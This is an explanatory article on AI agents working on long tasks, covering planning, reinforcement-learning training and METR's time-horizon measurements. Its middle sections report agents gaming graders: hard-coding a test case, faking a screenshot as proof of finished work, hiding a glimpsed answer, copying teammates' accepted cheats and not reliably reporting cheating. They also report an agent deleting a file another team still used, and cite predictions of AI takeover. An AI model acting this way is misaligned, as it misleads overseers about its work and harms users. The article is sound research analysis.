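Planning every step used more than three times as many tokens as planning every fourth step, and lost most of the benefit. The differences in reward are modest, but the same pattern appeared in a game of finding a route through a partly hidden network, where the agent that always planned kept changing its plan and doubled back more than any other. The best frequency depends on the model and the task. Gemini 2.5 Flash, a stronger model, did best in the network game with no plan or a single plan at the start.

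Paglieri and colleagues describe the decision as a comparison of benefit and cost. An agent should replan when

E[V(c, new plan) − V(c, old plan)] > C(tokens) + C(latency) + C(noise)

The left side is the expected improvement in future reward, given the current context c. The drawbacks of replanning are the text generated, the time lost and the instability from switching plans, which is worst when an agent switches often between poor plans. The benefit grows as the old plan becomes less suited to the situation, so surprises make replanning worthwhile sooner. A detailed list of moves goes out of date quickly, while a broad aim such as "find iron" lasts longer but gives less guidance.

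No agent calculates this inequality at each step. The experimenters first tried telling models to plan only when necessary, but the models tended to plan always or never. Training Llama 3.1 8B worked better. It first learned from examples that mixed planning and acting, then practised the game with rewards for success. It scored 0.387 using 1,714 tokens, slightly better than the much larger model with 85 percent fewer tokens. An equivalent model trained without plans scored 0.298. The examples were necessary for planning to help, since a model that went straight to practice did worse with planning (0.210) than without it (0.274).

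Even the best of these agents replanned imperfectly. As graded by another model, it completed 20 percent of its plans within 15 steps, and replacement was justified for another 41 percent. The remaining plans, about 39 percent, met neither standard.

### Planning inside the model

Developers used prompts to make early agents plan. *ReAct* supplied worked examples with written thoughts, and other systems added instructions to make a plan first. Developers now train models by reinforcement learning to reason at length before they answer, so models do much of this planning without a special prompt. In their comparison, Otani and colleagues gave GPT-5-mini only brief instructions and examples of tool calls. On KQA Pro, it still generated an average of 3,577 tokens per question when working step by step, about twice as many as when it planned first, because it reasoned afresh at every step.

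Old planning prompts can even cause problems. In Crafter, Gemini 2.5 Flash sometimes confused the marker for a plan with the markers it had learned to use for its own reasoning. Anthropic's engineer stopped dividing programming work into stages once Claude Opus 4.6 could do the work without them.

Training may also make written plans less necessary. When Paglieri and colleagues penalised their agent for every token of planning, it wrote fewer and shorter plans but scored about the same. They suggest that the model had absorbed the planning into its ordinary choice of actions. Writing less is efficient but leaves a supervisor with less to read or correct. When a person wrote its plans, the trained agent collected diamonds and completed the game, which it never did on its own.

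Wang, Wu and colleagues would object that better reasoning isn't the same as planning, since a model can reason well about each step and still choose a bad path. Llama 8B with their lookahead method often outperformed GPT-4o with ordinary step-by-step reasoning. But they define reasoning as choosing the action with the best immediate score, so their proof doesn't apply to a model that looks ahead by writing "if I edit this function, the website may not change". Their experiments are better evidence about older models than about current ones, which may do some of this lookahead in their own reasoning.

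### Judging a plan when feedback is slow

Almost every method so far needs some signal that a plan is going badly. For the hotel's discount, the agent can get some signals quickly by loading the website and checking the price of an eight-night stay. But it will take months to find out whether the discount brings in more guests, and a rainy summer or a competitor's sale could hide its effect.

When a long plan fails, it is also hard to tell from the final result alone which step was at fault. Chen and colleagues find that researchers increasingly score individual steps instead, but the person or model judging the steps may share the agent's mistaken assumption. M-Plan avoids part of the problem by revising its milestones only after a success, on the grounds that most failures come from following the milestones badly. That may be true in its benchmarks, but elsewhere this rule could keep a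 bad plan in place.

Sometimes an agent can't judge an option without doing much of the work of pursuing it. *TreeSeeker* (2026) makes this point about open-ended web research, where a line of inquiry may look weak until the agent has gathered the evidence. Dropping it early saves effort but may discard the right answer. A score based on the first few pages mostly measures how easy those pages were to find.

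A sensible precaution is for the agent to write down, along with the plan, what should happen if the plan is working and when to check. For the discount, it could check for the right price on the website within an hour and a first discounted booking within a week, then compare long stays with last year's in the autumn. If the expected results don't appear, the agent has a reason to replan even if no tool returned an error. It is unclear how much this would help, because the experiments here used games, simulated shops and questions with known answers, where feedback arrives within minutes.

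## Training for long tasks and the shortcuts it teaches

Planning research uses games and simulated shops partly because success in them is easy to check. Developers who train agents also need tasks that are easy to check, because they have to score thousands of attempts, too many for people to read.

Training often begins with imitation, in which the model learns to predict each action in recordings of good runs. Next comes reinforcement learning, in which the model practises tasks and training makes the actions in its better-scoring attempts more likely.

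### Eight attempts at one bug

Suppose a lab uses the hotel's failing test as a training task. It makes eight copies of the booking code and runs the agent once in each. One attempt passes the test and earns a reward of 1, and the other seven earn 0. Training then gives attempt i an advantage, using the formula with which Yu and colleagues trained a model to manage its memory:

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean) / standard deviation

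The mean reward is 0.125 and the standard deviation is 0.33. The successful attempt gets an advantage of (1 − 0.125) / 0.33 = +2.65, and each failure gets −0.38. Training makes an attempt's actions more likely if its advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative.

This method is called group relative policy optimization, and Cui and colleagues credit it to the Chinese company DeepSeek. An older method trains a second model, the critic, to estimate how well an attempt is going. Group relative policy optimization compares attempts with each other instead, which saves the memory a critic would need.

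The training software also limits how far one round of attempts can change the model. For each token, it calculates w, the token's new probability divided by its old one, and maximises

min(wA, clip(w, 1 − ε, 1 + ε)A)

where "clip" keeps w within the given range. If ε is 0.2 and the advantage is positive, making a token more than 20 percent likelier brings no further gain.

When all eight attempts in a group fail, every reward equals the mean and the model learns nothing from them. This is a serious problem for long tasks. If a model solves a task once in a hundred attempts, 92 percent of its groups of eight will contain no success.

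### Which step deserves the credit?

The formula gives every step in an attempt the same advantage. Suppose the successful agent reread a file for no reason in step 6 and found the missing leap-year rule in step 15. Both steps get +2.65. One of the failed agents may also have found the rule, then ruined its fix with a typo. Its discovery and its typo both get −0.38.

Much of this evens out over many attempts. The eight advantages add up to zero, so a useless action that appears equally in every attempt has roughly no net effect on training, while a useful action appears more often in the successes. But a long run has more actions to separate into useful and useless, and it takes more compute to repeat. The method also averages over an attempt's length, so a token in a 100,000-token success counts a tenth as much as one in a 10,000-token success.

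Working out which actions caused a result is called credit assignment. A developer can make it easier by rewarding intermediate steps, for example by giving the agent 0.2 for reproducing the hotel's bug, 0.3 for finding the faulty table and 0.5 for passing the test. The model can then learn something even from a group of attempts that all fail the test. But Chen and colleagues warn that if the step-by-step scores used for training and for evaluation mismeasure progress in the same way, a model could improve on both without getting better at the job.

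Another option is to restart the agent from the middle of a run. If the agent succeeds in four of eight continuations from just before an edit, but only one of eight from just after it, the edit probably did harm. This method takes many extra runs and works only where the harness can restore the environment. A critic can estimate the same difference without the restarts, but its estimates may be wrong.

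### KLong

The longest runs don't even fit in the model's context window, so the training software has to split them. KLong, the model from February 2026 that Liu and colleagues trained to reproduce research papers, is a good example of how this works:

1. An automated pipeline collected papers from three machine-learning conferences. An agent read each paper and its official code, then wrote a detailed scoring rubric.
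2. Claude 4.5 Sonnet attempted to reproduce the papers, and Liu and colleagues kept its better runs, which came to thousands of trajectories.
3. KLong learned to imitate these runs in overlapping pieces. A run of 700 turns could become five pieces, for example, if each covered up to 200 turns and shared 50 with the next.
4. KLong then practised by reinforcement learning with a time limit of two hours, later four and finally six. When time ran out, another language model judged the code against the rubric.

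Liu and colleagues lengthened the limit gradually because full attempts take too long to repeat throughout training. The table shows the average score on PaperBench's 20 papers after each stage.

| Training so far | PaperBench score |
| --- | --- |
| General training on code, mathematics and search | 38.6 |
| Imitation of split trajectories | 55.9 |
| Reinforcement learning, 2-hour limit | 57.3 |
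| Reinforcement learning, 4-hour limit | 58.7 |
| Reinforcement learning, 6-hour limit | 62.6 |

Imitation accounts for 17 of the 24 points gained. It also lengthened the average run from 1.5 hours to 8.9, so part of the improvement came from no longer stopping early. KLong scored higher than Kimi K2 Thinking (51.3), a model almost ten times its size, but lower than Claude 4.5 Sonnet (69.8), the model it had imitated.

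KLong's advantage formula subtracts the mean but doesn't divide by the standard deviation. With one success in eight attempts, it would give the success +0.875 and each failure −0.125. In practice the judge awards partial marks, so attempts seldom tie and a group without a complete success is still useful. Splitting makes it possible to train on very long runs, but every action within a piece still gets the same credit, so it doesn't identify which step mattered.

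Reinforcement learning on papers helped KLong only a little on other kinds of tasks. After this stage, it fixed 314 of 500 software bugs, up from 304, and completed 8 of 48 hard command-line tasks, up from 7. Differences this small could be due to chance. On security tasks, its successes rose from 15 in 300 to 23.

Liu and colleagues trained KLong with a cheaper judge, using rubrics written by an agent, to save money and to avoid training directly against the benchmark's own grader. The two judges ranked three other models in the same order, but the cheaper one gave higher scores, especially to the best model, GPT-5 (60.7, compared with 52.3 from the official judge). A model trained against a judge that scores too high may learn to write code that merely looks complete. KLong's scores in the table come from the official judge, so they show that it learned more than how to score well with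 the judge used in training.

### When the shortcut scores best

Liu and colleagues also blocked access to each paper's official code, because an agent could have copied it and earned a high mark. Scoring well without achieving the task's purpose is called reward hacking, and the advantage formula has no term that discourages it.

In the hotel example, an agent could leave the month table alone and add a line that returns three nights whenever a stay runs from 28 February to 2 March 2028. The test would pass, but guests who stay from 27 February would still get the wrong bill. Suppose two of the eight attempts do this, while the other six look for the real fault and fail. The two cheats each get +1.73 and the six honest attempts each get −0.58, so training makes the cheat more likely and the honest search less likely.

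This will happen more often on harder tasks, because a shortcut may be the only way to score. A second, hidden test with other dates would stop the shortcut from scoring. But all eight attempts would then fail and the model would learn nothing from them, so the lab would also need easier tasks or partial rewards to teach the honest fix.

### How often agents cheat

Some of the best evidence on cheating in long tasks comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models between 16 February and 16 March 2026 for its *Frontier Risk Report* (2026). Secure AI Now's *Frontier AI models are already misbehaving* reports that 16 percent of successful runs on the hardest evaluation tasks involved cheating. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) presents its figure as a minimum for long tasks, meaning those that would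 take a person hours. If an agent appeared to complete half of such tasks but cheated in 16 percent of those successes, its real success rate would be 42 percent.

Secure AI Now also describes some of the 44 incidents that METR documented. One agent produced a fake screenshot of a web app as evidence that it had finished the job. Another accidentally saw the correct answer, then widened the margin of error on its own estimate so that the result wouldn't look suspiciously precise.

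METR concludes that agents facing hard tasks routinely deceived people or overstepped their limits to complete the task, or to appear to have completed it. It knows of no case outside artificial scenarios in which an agent took egregious action to gain long-term power. The companies could withdraw without explanation and redact their own information, and METR avoided inviting comparisons between them, so its report is little help in choosing a model.

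The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the security company Gray Swan launched in December 2026, compares how often 20 models cheat on ordinary tasks, averaging each model's rate over 25 scenarios. The table shows eight of the models. The figures for the Claude models, Grok 4.7 and Gemini 3.8 Flash come from InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026), a Ukrainian news item on the results.

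| Model | Runs with cheating |
| --- | --- |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

According to Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, Gray Swan counts as cheating not only tricks against a grader but also crossing a boundary or reaching a goal in a way that undermines it. In one case, an agent that was supposed to free up space in a shared store deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using. Someone deploying an agent would want to know about that, but the broader definition means Gray Swan's percentages can't be compared directly with METR's.

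An average can also hide cheating that is concentrated in a few scenarios. A model that cheated in a fifth of its runs in one scenario and never in the other 24 would score 0.8 percent. A low score may also partly reflect a model's ability to recognise a test, as peralice's small experiment with Fable 5.2 suggests.

Even so, a range from 0.8 to 62.8 percent is too wide to explain by such details alone. Training capable agents evidently does not have to lead to frequent cheating.

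### A flaw in the grader or in the goal?

If reward hacking is mainly a fault in graders and test environments, developers can fix it one gap at a time. The US standards agency NIST gives examples of such gaps. In SWE-bench Verified, a programming benchmark, agents must repair old bugs in public software, so an agent with access to a later version of the code may be able to look up the repair. On 40 cybersecurity tasks, NIST found three cases in which GPT-5 had used a solution from the internet and one in which o3 had. Developers can close these gaps by removing later versions of the code and cutting off internet access.

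At the Hinton Lectures in Toronto in November 2026, Paul Christiano and Geoffrey Hinton argued that training rewards a model for high scores, which is different from teaching it to help people, and that models are learning to game the grading (Field, 2026, *Sock puppets*). Hinton is a pioneer of neural networks. Christiano helped invent reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains models on people's ratings of their answers, and he recently joined OpenAI's board. He told the audience that there is "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years".

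The disagreement is about what a model learns from a reward. One model might learn to do what its users intend, and another to score well. They behave differently only where the grader is wrong or missing, so training on correctly graded tasks can't distinguish them. Repairing a grader removes one opportunity to cheat, but the second model will look for another, and it will eventually find work that nobody can grade properly. Hinton has the same worry about people supervising systems far more intelligent than themselves.

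Both sides expect better graders to help for now. According to the host's summary of the interview *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026), Christiano agrees that they will help for the next few generations of models. He doubts that any single current approach has better than even odds of keeping a superintelligence under control. He puts the risk of a takeover in the next year closer to 10 percent than to 1 percent, partly because he sees about a one in three chance of superintelligence within that year if development doesn't slow. Cheating rates alone can't support such a forecast, which also depends on how fast AI improves and how companies respond.

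The current evidence doesn't settle which kind of model results from training. The low rates on Gray Swan's tracker would be expected if developers were closing gaps, but also if the model had learned that cheating on tests gets caught. METR's observation that deception served the task at hand fits both explanations. A more telling test would give an agent a new kind of loophole in a setting it believed was real, with no sign that anyone would check.

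### Does cheating spread?

Cawley (2026), in *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*, quotes the view that a model's small cheats are a warning about higher-stakes settings. This holds only if habits learned on one task carry over to others. KLong's modest gains outside PaperBench suggest that skills carry over to some extent, and shortcuts might too.

*Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) shows that cheating can spread without any training. In 17 experiments with six frontier models, teams of agents worked on problems and could see a record of their teammates' submissions. When told that work passing the visible tests would be accepted, 33 percent of agents cheated in the first round, before there was anything to copy. Among agents that then saw a teammate's cheat accepted, 94 percent cheated.

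The habit also carried over to new work. Vaid gave agents a different problem with an empty record. Of the agents that had earlier seen an accepted cheat, 70 percent cheated again, compared with 32 percent of those that had seen nothing. In networks of 256 agents, 44 percent of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2 percent of the rest.

These agents picked up the habit from text in their context, which a harness can clear. A cheat that training has rewarded is part of the model and present in every task, so it could spread further or less far than Vaid's figures suggest. The experiments are more directly useful for running agents with a shared memory. Most agents copied a cheat even when the record labelled it as rejected, so it is safer to remove a rejected cheat from the record than leave it as a warning.

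### What reduces cheating

The simplest remedy is to tell the agent not to cheat. Kouremetis (2026), in *Every Model Cheats*, tried this with 22 models on 23 cybersecurity tasks. With the ordinary prompt, 37.1 percent of the passes involved cheating, and excluding them lowered the average pass rate from 41.5 percent to 26.1 percent. Some models searched for published solutions, and others read the answer from the test system's files.

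A second prompt required an honest solution and ruled out searching for the answer. A third listed the forbidden methods and warned that cheating meant automatic failure. The overall cheating rate fell from 33.0 to 8.5 percent, a large benefit for a few lines of text, though the article's summary is that the models cheated regardless. The remaining cheating shifted from web searches towards probing the test system. Kouremetis also reports that the stricter prompts increased cheating in four models. But each model attempted each task only once per prompt, for 1,518 runs in total, so one extra instance of cheating raises a model's rate by more than four percentage points. Some of those increases may be due to chance.

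Instructions don't make an agent's own account of its work trustworthy. The UK's AI Security Institute reports in *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* that it found cheating in all of its capability evaluations. Every model it tested for this behaviour attempted to cheat, and the models did not reliably report it. A developer who wants training data free of cheating or an accurate success rate therefore has to inspect the trajectories as well as the results. In the hotel example, anyone who read the code change would notice the special line for one pair of dates, but the agent might say in its closing message only that the test now passes.

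## How errors accumulate and how task length is measured

Even an agent that never cheats makes mistakes, and a longer task gives it more chances to make one that ruins the result. The simplest way to estimate the chance of failure is to assume that every step has the same small risk of such a mistake, regardless of earlier steps. Measurements of real agents show where this assumption fails.

### One mistake in a hundred steps

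Suppose the hotel company's agent gets each step right with probability p. If a single mistake ruins the job, and mistakes occur independently of each other, its chance of completing n steps is

P(success) = pⁿ

| Success per step | 10 steps | 100 steps | 500 steps | Steps at which success falls to 50% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 99% | 90% | 37% | 0.7% | 69 |
| 99.9% | 99% | 90% | 61% | 693 |
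| 99.99% | 99.9% | 99% | 95% | 6,931 |

Each row has a tenth of the error rate of the row above, so the agent can complete tasks ten times as long. On a test of single steps, improving from 99 to 99.9 percent would be barely noticeable. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) argues that slowing progress on short tests can therefore hide rapid progress on long tasks.

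The formula underestimates success on most real work, because many mistakes do no lasting harm. The best agents now get through a simulated year of Vending-Bench, at least 3,000 messages, without breaking down. Even if an agent got each step right 99.9 percent of the time, only 5 percent of such runs would be free of mistakes. These agents probably make more than a few mistakes, so they must recover from most of them.

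### A half-life for agents

Steps are also an awkward unit, since one agent may do with a single command what another does with five. Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, measured tasks by the time a skilled person needs for them. In *Is there a Half-Life for the Success Rates of AI Agents?* (2025), he suggested that an agent has the same chance of failing in each minute of that human time. Statisticians call this chance the hazard rate, λ. If it is constant, the probability of success on a task of length t is

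S(t) = e^(−λt) = 2^(−t/T₅₀)

where T₅₀ is the length at which the agent succeeds half the time. It works like the half-life of a radioactive substance. An agent with a half-life of two hours succeeds at 50 percent of two-hour tasks, 25 percent of four-hour tasks and 12.5 percent of six-hour tasks.

The half-life also determines how long a task can be at any other success rate q:

T_q = T₅₀ × ln q / ln 0.5

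The multiplier is 0.32 for 80 percent reliability and 0.0145, or about one sixty-ninth, for 99 percent. An agent with a half-life of 12 hours would therefore be 99 percent reliable only on tasks of about ten minutes or less. The prediction for 80 percent is easy to test because METR publishes estimates at both 50 and 80 percent.

### How METR measures a time horizon

Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, introduced METR's time horizon, the length of task (in human working time) that an agent completes at a stated success rate, using 170 tasks that a program can score. These are some of them:

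| Time for a skilled person | Task |
| --- | --- |
| 3 seconds | Pick out the shell script from four file names |
| 1 minute | Look up a simple fact on Wikipedia |
| 9 minutes | Fix an error in the input files of a molecular simulation |
| 56 minutes | Write a program that converts data files, working out the rules from examples |
| 8 hours | Make a financial testing tool 30 times faster by writing code for graphics chips |

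METR measures the length of most tasks by timing professionals in software, machine learning or cybersecurity, who have about five years' experience on average. On the longer tasks, they work in the same environment as the agents while METR records their screens, and they earn bonuses for succeeding and for being fast. METR takes the geometric mean of the times from successful attempts, so if one person needs one hour and another needs four, the task counts as two hours long. When no usable human time exists, an expert estimates how long the task would take.

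An agent then attempts every task several times, usually six or eight, with the same instructions as the people. METR checks the runs for cheating and corrects the scores. Finally, it fits a curve to the agent's results:

p = σ(β(ln h − ln t)), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

Here t is the human time for a task and p is the predicted success rate. The fitting procedure chooses the h and β that best match the results. If t equals h, the bracket is zero and σ gives 0.5, so h is the 50 percent horizon. β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The horizon for any other success rate q is

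T_q = h × (1/q − 1)^(1/β)

In March 2026, Alexander Barry of METR estimated h for Claude Opus 4.6 at 11 hours 59 minutes. His figures imply a β of about 0.6, which makes the curve shallow. The predicted success rate is 80 percent on tasks of about 1 hour 10 minutes, 50 percent at 12 hours and 30 percent at 48 hours.

As METR explains in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the time horizon measures the difficulty of the tasks, though people often misread it as the length of time an agent can work on its own. Agents usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people. The tasks are nearly all in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, so a 12-hour horizon doesn't mean that an agent can do any 12-hour job. METR expects horizons to vary by several orders of magnitude across all economically valuable work.

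The human in the comparison is a newcomer, such as a freelancer who has never worked on the project. A task must be a single piece of work that nobody could easily split up. Fixing the hotel company's 600 broken tests would count as 600 short tasks, even if it took a person months.

### Testing the half-life

The following ratios come from METR's estimates for three models. *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) relays the estimates for GPT-5. For Opus 4.6, Barry gives an 80 percent horizon of 1 hour 16 minutes, after a correction that raised it 9 percent from about 1 hour 10 minutes.

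| Model | 50% horizon | 80% horizon | Ratio | 80% horizon that Ord's model predicts |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 59 min | 15 min | 0.25 | 19 min |
| GPT-5 | 2 h 17 min | 25 min | 0.18 | 44 min |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 11 h 59 min | 1 h 10 min | 0.10 | 3 h 51 min |

All three ratios are below 0.32, and the ratio for Opus 4.6 is less than a third of that value. For tasks of 3 hours 51 minutes, the half-life model predicts that Opus 4.6 will succeed 80 percent of the time, but METR's curve predicts 66 percent.

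Part of the mismatch comes from the way METR fits its curve. Agents occasionally fail very easy tasks, and because the logistic formula gives such failures almost no probability, they make the fitted curve shallower. This lowers the 80 percent horizon and raises the 50 percent one. When Barry counted every task under 15 minutes as a success, the 50 percent horizon for Opus 4.6 became 9 hours and the 80 percent horizon a little over 2 hours, which is still only about a quarter as long.

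Barry also tried a Weibull curve, which engineers use to model the failure of machine parts. It has a shape parameter k:

S(t) = e^(−(t/a)^k)

The constant a sets the time scale. If k is 1, this is Ord's model. If k is below 1, the hazard falls as the task goes on. Barry's Weibull estimates for Opus 4.6, before correction for noise, are roughly 11 hours and 1 hour 8 minutes. They imply a k of about 0.5, which means this agent is most likely to fail early in a task.

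The choice of curve matters most when high reliability is needed. For Opus 4.6, Ord's formula gives a 99 percent horizon of about ten minutes, while METR's logistic curve gives about 20 seconds. METR doesn't publish 99 percent horizons because measuring them would take many more very short tasks, and a few broken tasks could distort the result.

### Tasks that always fail

Tasks of the same length differ in difficulty, and this could explain a falling hazard more simply than agents getting better as they work. An agent that is still on course after ten hours probably has a task it is good at.

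METR reports direct evidence of this for GPT-5, using tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, close to the model's 50 percent horizon. The agent succeeded every time on about a third of these tasks, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If each run had independently had a 50 percent chance of success, all six runs would have had the same outcome on only 3 percent of the tasks.

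The same pattern appears across many models. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Nguyen and Fithian (2026) reanalysed METR's data on 26 models and 228 tasks. For 83 percent of model-task pairs, all runs had the same result. If runs were independent and success depended only on task length, the figure would be about 60 percent.

Such a mixture lowers Ord's ratio even if Ord is right about each kind of task. Suppose half of an agent's tasks suit it and have a half-life of 24 hours, while the other half don't and have a half-life of one hour. Each half follows the constant-hazard formula exactly, but together they give a 50 percent horizon of 3 hours 25 minutes and an 80 percent horizon of 41 minutes, a ratio of 0.20. So METR's figures rule out a single constant hazard for all tasks, but each kind of task could still have its own. Chen and colleagues list as an open question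 whether any general theory can predict reliability on long tasks.

For the hotel company, an agent with a 50 percent success rate may therefore be quite predictable in practice. If it always succeeds at changing the website and never at changing the billing system, the company can learn which jobs to give it. An average success rate by task length would not show this difference.

### Mistakes that lead to more mistakes

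Errors early in a run can also make later errors more likely. Sinha, Arun and colleagues tested this with a task that required no planning or outside knowledge. In each turn, the model received some words, looked up their numbers in a supplied dictionary and added them to a running total. The researchers then altered the record of earlier turns so that a chosen share of the model's past answers were wrong. The more errors the record contained, the less accurate the model's next answer was, and this was also true of larger models.

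A language model continues the text it receives, so a record full of mistakes makes it more likely to produce more of them. Models that reasoned before answering largely avoided this problem in these tests, so it may be less serious for current agents, nearly all of which reason first. But such models can still act on a false statement in their own notes, as Gemini did when it searched Pokémon Blue for tea, an item that isn't in the game.

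Some failures are visible in the trajectory well before the end. Kwa and colleagues had people read failed runs by two older models and sort them by cause:

| Cause of failure | GPT-4 (November 2023) | o1 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Repeating failed actions | 12 | 2 |
| Abandoning the task early | 8 | 16 |
| Wrong calculation or reasoning | 6 | 7 |
| Poor plan or choice of tool | 4 | 6 |
| Other | 1 | 1 |

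A harness can detect the repetition without knowing the right answer, for instance by counting identical tool calls that return the same error. It could then stop the run, or clear the failed attempts from the context and leave a note of what didn't work. Early abandonment is harder to catch, because an agent that submits an answer before it has read all the relevant code looks much like one that has finished. The harness could at least reject answers submitted before the tests have run.

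The counts come from only 63 runs, and o1's failures were on harder tasks, so the counts don't show that o1 was more inclined to give up. They do suggest why horizons grew. Kwa and colleagues attribute the growth mainly to models becoming more reliable and adapting better to mistakes, along with better reasoning and tool use.

### Tests, retries and checkpoints

Even imperfect error detection makes a big difference. Suppose the hotel's agent gets 99 percent of steps right, and a test catches 90 percent of its mistakes immediately and allows one retry. If the retry is as reliable as the first attempt, success per step becomes

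0.99 + 0.01 × 0.9 × 0.99 = 0.9989

Over 100 steps, the chance of success rises from 37 to 90 percent. The agent has not become any better at the work itself.

If a test can only run at intervals, the harness can save a checkpoint each time the work passes. Suppose a reliable test runs after every 10 steps, and a failure sends the agent back to the last checkpoint. The agent then needs about 111 steps on average to complete a 100-step job. If it could test only at the end and had to restart after each failure, it would need about 273. Both figures assume that the harness can restore everything to its earlier state.

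Retries help much less when failures are concentrated in the same tasks. Suppose an agent succeeds half the time and can make eight attempts, with a test that recognises a correct result. If the attempts were independent, at least one would succeed in 99.6 percent of cases. But if a third of the tasks always succeed, a third always fail and the rest succeed half the time, the figure is 67 percent. For the tasks that always fail, the agent needs something new, such as another tool, missing information or a person's help.

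### From an hour to a working week

METR's first tasks soon became too easy. In early 2026, METR expanded the collection to 228 tasks and increased the number that take a person at least eight hours from 14 to 31. It had human timings for only 5 of these 31. By May, METR was warning that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

METR's next update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), came out in November and added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the newest models, including GPT-6 Astra, can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this length doubles roughly every 3.6 months. Kwa and colleagues measured a much longer doubling time of seven months for 2019 to 2025.

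The progress surprised people who follow it closely. In January 2026 Ajeya Cotra, who later joined METR, predicted a 50 percent horizon of about 24 hours by the end of the year, with only a one in five chance of exceeding about 40 hours. By early March she wrote in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that this was much too conservative (Cotra, 2026). If the horizon doubles every 3.6 months, it grows tenfold in a year and would go from a working week to a working month in about seven months, reaching a month during 2027. Kwa and colleagues had extrapolated that it would reach a month between late 2028 and early 2031.

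The models did worse on work that required judgement. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes two of the new tests. In one, models designed AI evaluations, none of which METR's staff considered useful. In the other, models graded philosophical arguments and did worse than humans. Reinforcement learning is hard to apply to a choice like which research direction to pursue, because the result may take months to appear and there may be no agreed way to score it.

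OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), from the same week, measures how agents performed on tasks that OpenAI's researchers gave them, which are closer to ordinary work. In October, the agents completed an estimated 46 percent of the tasks that would take a person two to four hours without help, up from 23 percent in March. Udinmwen's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (2026) reports that the rate depended heavily on the type of work. Agents succeeded at 79 percent of checks on training runs but failed at 75 percent of complex coding tasks for inference software, which runs a finished model.

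### How firm are the estimates?

The horizon of any single model is very uncertain. Cotra gives a 95 percent confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours for Opus 4.6. Barry's reanalysis shows how much the central estimate moves under different reasonable choices:

| Analysis of Claude Opus 4.6 | 50% horizon |
| --- | --- |
| Standard method | 11 h 59 min |
| All tasks under 15 minutes counted as successes | about 9 h |
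| Correction for errors in the human times | 7 h 38 min |
| Only tasks that METR has kept private | 7 h 11 min |
| Private tasks and correction for errors | 5 h 20 min |

The drop on private tasks comes almost entirely from Opus 4.6 doing unusually well on a few public research-engineering tasks. Having seen the public tasks in training could also explain a drop, but Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on them, and simple checks found no sign of memorisation. Barry takes the difference as an example of how much a few tasks can matter. He considers the choice of tasks the largest source of error, often a factor of two in either direction.

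The human times are also imprecise. Barry estimates that 80 percent of individual timings are within a factor of three of a task's true length, and 80 percent of expert estimates are within a factor of four. METR has therefore probably overestimated the length of some of the tasks it lists as longest, which inflates the horizons of the best models.

The growth rate is more reliable than the individual horizons. If METR's tasks are easy for their length, every model's horizon comes out too long, but the ratio between an old model and a new one barely changes. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, carried the uncertainty in the human times through the whole calculation. The doubling time moved by less than 10 percent in every version, while a consistent error in the timings could shift individual horizons by a factor of 2.3. One untested possibility is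 that METR gave the harder tasks to stronger people, which would make the times for those tasks too short compared with those for easy tasks and could change the doubling time.

The choice of tasks affects the trend more. When METR revised its collection in early 2026, its estimate of the doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 to 131 days. GPT-4's estimated horizon dropped by up to 57 percent and GPT-5's rose by 55 percent. METR thinks the new tasks probably differ slightly in difficulty from the old ones. The doubling time of 3.6 months reported in November comes from a collection that METR has changed again, so some of the apparent acceleration since 2025 may be due to the change in tasks.

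Nguyen and Fithian question whether equal steps on METR's chart mean equal progress. METR's formula assumes that a task's difficulty for an AI rises in a straight line with the logarithm of the time the task takes a human. They replaced the line with a flexible curve that could only rise, and found that it was almost flat between 2 and 30 minutes. An agent that can do a 3-minute task can therefore nearly do a 30-minute one, but the same tenfold step from 30 minutes to 5 hours is much harder. Their method predicted held-out results better than the best version of METR's on all 12 measures.

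The corrections are largest for models with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes, from around the time of GPT-4, and the methods nearly agree on the strongest models. Nguyen and Fithian don't dispute that growth has been exponential. They also calculated a general ability score for each model without converting it to human time, and after rescaling, these scores matched METR's horizons almost perfectly. METR's chart may therefore be a good record of ability even where its time labels are misleading.

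Their warning about longer tasks is more relevant now. The old collection stopped at tasks of about 30 hours, and difficulty may not keep rising at the same rate beyond that. If it levels off again between one day and one week, a small improvement in a model could produce a large jump in its measured task length.

### Tidy tasks and real work

Critics also object that METR's tasks are unlike most jobs. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* objects to people sharing the chart as a sign that AI may soon replace a large share of knowledge workers. METR agrees that the chart doesn't show this. Its tasks come with clear instructions and a scoring program, whereas most jobs involve other people and goals that no program can score. In a follow-up study, METR found that agents did substantially worse when it judged their work as a whole instead of by an automatic test.

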